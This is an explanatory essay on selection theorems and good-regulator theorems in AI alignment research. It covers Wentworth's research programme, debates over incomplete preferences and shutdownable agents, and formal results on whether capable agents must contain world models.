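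Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that let people shut them down, so the reversal mattered to that work. Thornley replied that the example depends on vetoes by people who don't look ahead. An agent that foresees a chance at pepperoni can accept anchovy on the way without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth objected that agents usually don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and apply the same policy to lotteries, but conceded that the agent's indifference to completing its preferences was still an open problem.

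Thornley seems right that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. But the selection programme doesn't require an agent to notice its own losses, because training or evolution can penalise them from outside. Thornley accepts that an optimiser that looks ahead might complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead, provided some trades are more likely than others.

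Wentworth and Lorell's later *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) does not involve trades or exploitation. An agent moves between states, and only the final state has value. Suppose the agent can always reach every state but always stays where it is. That policy is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, since otherwise the agent should leave the worse ones. They prove more generally which policies are optimal only under such equal values. A commenter objected that assigning a value to each final state assumes most of what a coherence theorem should prove. The objection applies to Thornley's case in particular, because numerical values make every pair of outcomes comparable and therefore assume completeness.

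### Where the programme went

In *The Plan*, published at the end of 2021, Wentworth gave his approach to alignment a better than even chance of working in time. He planned to work out abstraction first, meaning which high-level summaries of the world are natural to use, and then turn to selection theorems, which he expected to take him most of the way to a solution. The Gooder Regulator Theorem shows why abstraction might come first, because it takes the system state S as given and so leaves open which features of the world a model should represent.

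Wentworth told AXRP in May 2022 that "selection theorems" was "a bad name". He also thought researchers lacked the right language for modularity. They usually treat a network as a graph and look for clusters of connections, but he wanted to measure the information that flows between parts. That year he mentored a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, and the team published its work as *Selection Theorems: Modularity*.

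Vika, who reviewed the original post for LessWrong, considered the agenda one of the most useful in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to machine learning. About two years after the post, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had seen little research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether they were too hard for the field at the time. He still valued the lesson that any argument about coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection. Others have since used the name, including Aran Nayebi, who gave it to a set of theorems in 2026.

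Wentworth himself kept working on abstraction. *The Plan* (2023) proposes understanding agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, then finding a good target among them and redirecting the AI's search towards it. He and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. Roughly, a natural latent is a variable that can be estimated from each of many separate parts of a system and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. An example is the energy of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable region is enough to estimate it, and once it is known, one region gives almost no further information about a distant one.

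At the end of 2025, Wentworth wrote in *The Plan* that natural latents were a major foothold, but that his main focus had moved to finding the next one. He is taking two approaches. The first starts from physical systems such as the gas. The second starts from minds and looks for general laws about how patterns in the world become part of trained or evolved systems. The second approach is close to the question he asked in 2021, though he no longer uses the name "selection theorems" for it, and he describes it as wide open.

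He suggested singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of its optima, as a probable foundation. A commenter thought that the basic version of the theory leaves out how training searches, because it treats learning as a comparison of all possible networks, while gradient descent uses only local information around the current one. Training has almost no chance of finding a solution with 1,000 interdependent parts if none of them helps until all are in place, but it can find one if it can learn the parts in small groups that each improve performance. If that is right, a theorem about what training selects would have to account for the path to an optimum as well as its breadth.

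## Whether the result reaches trained AI systems

One commenter under Wentworth's 2021 post was amazed that it might be provable, and not just plausible, that a neural network trained on varied enough tasks must hold a model of the world. In this reading, X is the training data, M is the network's weights and Y is new inputs. Rohin Shah read the theorem the same way in his newsletter summary, with an image classifier as the example. Training extracts information from a set of images and stores it in the weights, and the network later has to label new images without going back to the old ones.

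Wentworth broadly agreed, but said each architecture would need careful setup to decide which part counts as the regulator, which as the stored summary, and so on. He expected this to work for most current architectures, but didn't plan to do it himself.

### Which conditions a network meets

The condition that information arrives in stages fits training well, because a finished network runs on its weights and no longer has the training data. It fits less well within a single conversation, where X would be the earlier messages and Y the latest question. A recurrent network reads its input step by step and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so it has to summarise X. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, can access the whole conversation at every step, so it doesn't need to summarise X.

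Networks only partly meet the other three conditions. Training doesn't produce optimal decisions, and as the two-bet example showed, a regulator can perform well and still merge quite different posteriors.

Training also doesn't minimise storage. Under the theorem, the same data should always lead to the same M, but two training runs on the same data end with different weights if they start from different random weights. The theorem therefore no longer rules out irrelevant detail in the weights, but an optimal network would still need different weights for different posteriors.

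The excited commenter conceded that the tasks in real training might not be varied enough, and expected a network to store whatever had mattered to its performance so far. Later work supports something close to this expectation, which is weaker than the theorem's claim.

### Agents that cope with changed environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables influence others, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable at a certain value, and tells the agent what has changed. In one of their examples, a doctor who moves to a ward where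 the patients have received a treatment has to judge their risks without a trial period.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's optimal decisions under every such intervention are enough to reconstruct the causal network behind the utility, including variables the agent never sees. The method relies on random mixtures of interventions. Suppose a drug helps after change A and harms after change B, and the agent knows only that A has happened with probability q and B otherwise. If it starts giving the drug when q reaches 0.25, the benefit under A must be three times the harm under B. Enough of these switch points determine all the probabilities. If the agent falls short of optimal by a small regret, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction can miss weak causal links. They tried the method on 1,000 random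 simulated environments, each with a binary decision and two binary hidden variables.

Another commenter under Wentworth's post thought these assumptions far weaker and more realistic than those of the 1970 theorem. That seems generous, because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. The agent's decision also can't affect the environment, which excludes thermostats and robots. Richens and Everitt expect they can drop this second restriction, and a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) appears, from the follow-up's title, to do so.

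### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent sees the full state, and its actions affect what happens next. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the current state and action. They assume that for any goal of up to n steps, the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

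The proof gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed. It can open with move L, and then a certain action must lead to a certain state at most k times in 20 tries. Or it can open with move R, and then this must happen more than k times. If the true probability is 0.35, an optimal agent opens with R for every k up to 6 and with L from 7 onwards. The switch shows that the probability is close to 7/20. For a transition with probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

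√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Long goals can make up for poor performance. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,001, p can be estimated to within about 0.07 from the choices of an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best success rate. But the probabilities of rare transitions can stay unknown. With p = 0.01 and n = 51, the estimate from even an optimal agent can be off by 0.02, which is twice p. Richens and colleagues also prove that if all the goals concern only the next step, an optimal agent's choices put no limits on the transition probabilities.

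They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04, so good average performance may be enough for the method to work.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between L and R always gets at least half the best success rate, so the theorem would show nothing under a looser limit. Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that work for deterministic agents. If p = 0.2, an optimal agent would rather aim for seven failures in a row than one success,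 but would rather aim for one success than eight failures in a row. Those two choices show that p is between 0.188 and 0.204.

Cifuentes's stranger result, for partly hidden environments, holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent only has to choose the right first move and then act at random, since with no deadline it will eventually make all the required tries. It can reach a goal without ever knowing it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent that can't tell any states apart can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities.

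### A model in the policy

All of these results are about behaviour. A lookup table with an opening move for every goal would satisfy them, and someone outside the agent calculates the probabilities from the switch points. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

They compare this with interpretability research, which looks for models in a network's activations, the values its units take as it runs. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so it works for any architecture, even when the weights are private. But an agent that knows a lot and plans badly could fail the test, even if a search of its activations might find the knowledge.

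An agent with a single goal reveals much less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that maximises one reward and always takes the same action in the same state. With n states and m actions, the agent has mⁿ possible policies. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, each policy is optimal in an equal share of them, so learning which one is optimal gives n log₂ m bits about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities.

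A policy that takes the same action in every state provides the same 46 bits, much as Thobani's fixed putter counted as a model. An observer who knows that the policy is optimal has this information, but the agent itself may contain nothing that resembles a model. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a model takes.

An older result, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, is closer to Conant and Ashby's entropy criterion. It says that a controller can reduce a system's entropy by at most the amount a blind controller could, plus the number of bits that the controller's action shares with the system's initial state. Suppose a system has eight equally likely states and the available actions only rearrange them. A blind controller then can't reduce the entropy, so reducing it from 3 bits to 1 takes at least 2 bits of information about the initial state. The theorem doesn't need Wentworth's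 memory bottleneck, but it concerns only the amount of information, not how the controller holds it.

### Low average regret as a series of bets

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) builds on Wentworth's selection programme and bears more directly on the agent's memory. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average over a set of tasks, and allows the agent to act partly at random.

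Each task is a bet on whether some event will happen. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret, measured as the share of the best possible success rate that it loses, is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

For example, if an event has a 75% chance and the agent bets against it a tenth of the time, it wins 70% of its bets instead of 75%, for a regret of 0.067. If the event is close to a coin toss, both bets are about equally good, so low regret is no evidence of what the agent knows. Nayebi therefore considers only bets where m is at least some chosen margin γ. For those bets, w is at most δ/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

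When the agent sees the full state, the bets are the same as before: will a given transition happen at most k times in n tries, or more often? Adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more often" over all values of k gives an estimate of the switch point. If δ is now the average regret over all transitions and all values of k, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√n + δ/c, where t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)]

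plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. The first part allows for mistakes on nearly even bets, and the second for mistakes on the rest. With γ = 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67, so 400 tries and an average regret of 0.02 give an error of at most about 0.12, ignoring the last term. With n = 1 the bound is useless, because t is never below 1 and no probability can be wrong by more than 1. A bet on a single try can show at most whether the probability is above one half.

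Low average regret is also weaker evidence of a useful model in a large environment. With 50 states, the average transition probability is 1/50, so a "model" that sets every probability to zero has an average error of 0.02. An agent that always bets on "at most k" and then acts at random has an average regret of about 0.02 or less, without using any information about the transitions. Nayebi's theorem still holds here, but the model it guarantees is worthless. For hidden states, Nayebi adds a condition that rules out such one-sided tests.

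### What the agent has to remember

When part of the state is hidden, the agent has to rely on its history of observations and actions. A test is now a question about whether certain observations will follow if the agent takes certain actions. M is whatever part of the history the agent's bets depend on.

Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the test has at least a 75% chance of success after one and at most a 25% chance after the other. If M is the same in both cases, the agent bets with the same probabilities in both, so its probabilities of making the worse bet add up to 1. Its average regret over the two histories is then at least c/2, or one third. If such cases make up 30% of the evaluation, its overall regret is at least 0.1. An agent with overall regret below 0.1 must therefore have the same M for such histories in less than 30% of the evaluation.

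This is an approximate version of the half of Wentworth's proof that shows M must separate different posteriors. It holds even if the agent makes some mistakes and M isn't minimal. M doesn't have to discard irrelevant information, so a transformer can satisfy the theorem by keeping the whole conversation. Nayebi proves that if two agents discard everything the tests don't require, their memories match, up to relabelling, as regret approaches zero.

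M still need not reveal any probabilities, since a perfect bettor makes the same bet on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. Nayebi solves this by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with K different chances of winning. The point where the agent switches from one to the other then reveals the probability, as a full range of prices did in the betting example. The mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret δ of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15. Nayebi suggests that this method could work on frontier AI agents.

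The agent has to remember only distinctions that the tests depend on. For example, a hidden coin could decide the next state in two possible worlds. In one world the agent's action makes no difference, and in the other, changing the action reverses the result. Each action leads to each state half the time in both worlds, so any bet on the next state has the same odds in both, even though the worlds differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

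Nayebi also derives what the paper calls informational modularity. If the tests fall into separate groups, M has to keep the distinctions required for each group. This doesn't show that a network stores those distinctions in separate parts, the kind of structure Wentworth hoped a modularity theorem would explain.

### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator but requires an observer to interpret the agent's states. They call an agent a good regulator if some set of combined states of agent and environment contains only acceptable states, and the two never leave that set once they are in it. The observer can interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these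 beliefs always change consistently as new sensor readings arrive.

For example, suppose a thermostat turns its heater off at 22 degrees and on at 20, and the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. Starting from 20 degrees with the heater on, the room is always at 20 or 21 degrees when the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. Kennaway's thermostat has a model in this sense, but he could accept that without changing his mind about its manual.

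The observer decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set of states to use. The model can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so one belief that never changes. A detective who gradually rules out suspects has beliefs that change with the evidence, so the observer learns something from the interpretation. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which uses algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces some data), similarly warns that simple output doesn't generally prove that a regulator and its world share information.

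Any trained network that regulates something has a model in this sense, but so does a doorstop. Nayebi's memory theorem distinguishes the two, because a doorstop can't respond differently to two histories that call for opposite bets.

### Evidence from a trained network

The best-known evidence from inside a network comes from Othello. As Richens and Everitt report, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves, and researchers found a representation of the board in its activations. When they changed this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board, even for boards unlike any in its training data. The network therefore uses the representation, which testing its choices alone could not have shown.

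Richens and colleagues distinguish a representation of the current state, such as this one, from a model that predicts how the state will change. They also warn that such experiments risk circularity, because they assume that the agent responds sensibly to interventions, which is close to assuming a causal model. That worry seems less serious here, since the experimenters observed the response rather than assuming it.

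The Othello network only partly meets the conditions of Wentworth's theorem. Different boards usually allow different moves, so the task is fairly rich. But the network is a transformer and can look back at every earlier move, so it doesn't have to summarise the game as a board. It does so anyway, perhaps because legal moves are easier to work out from a board than from a list of moves. If so, it learned a model because the computation was difficult, a factor Wentworth's theorem leaves out.
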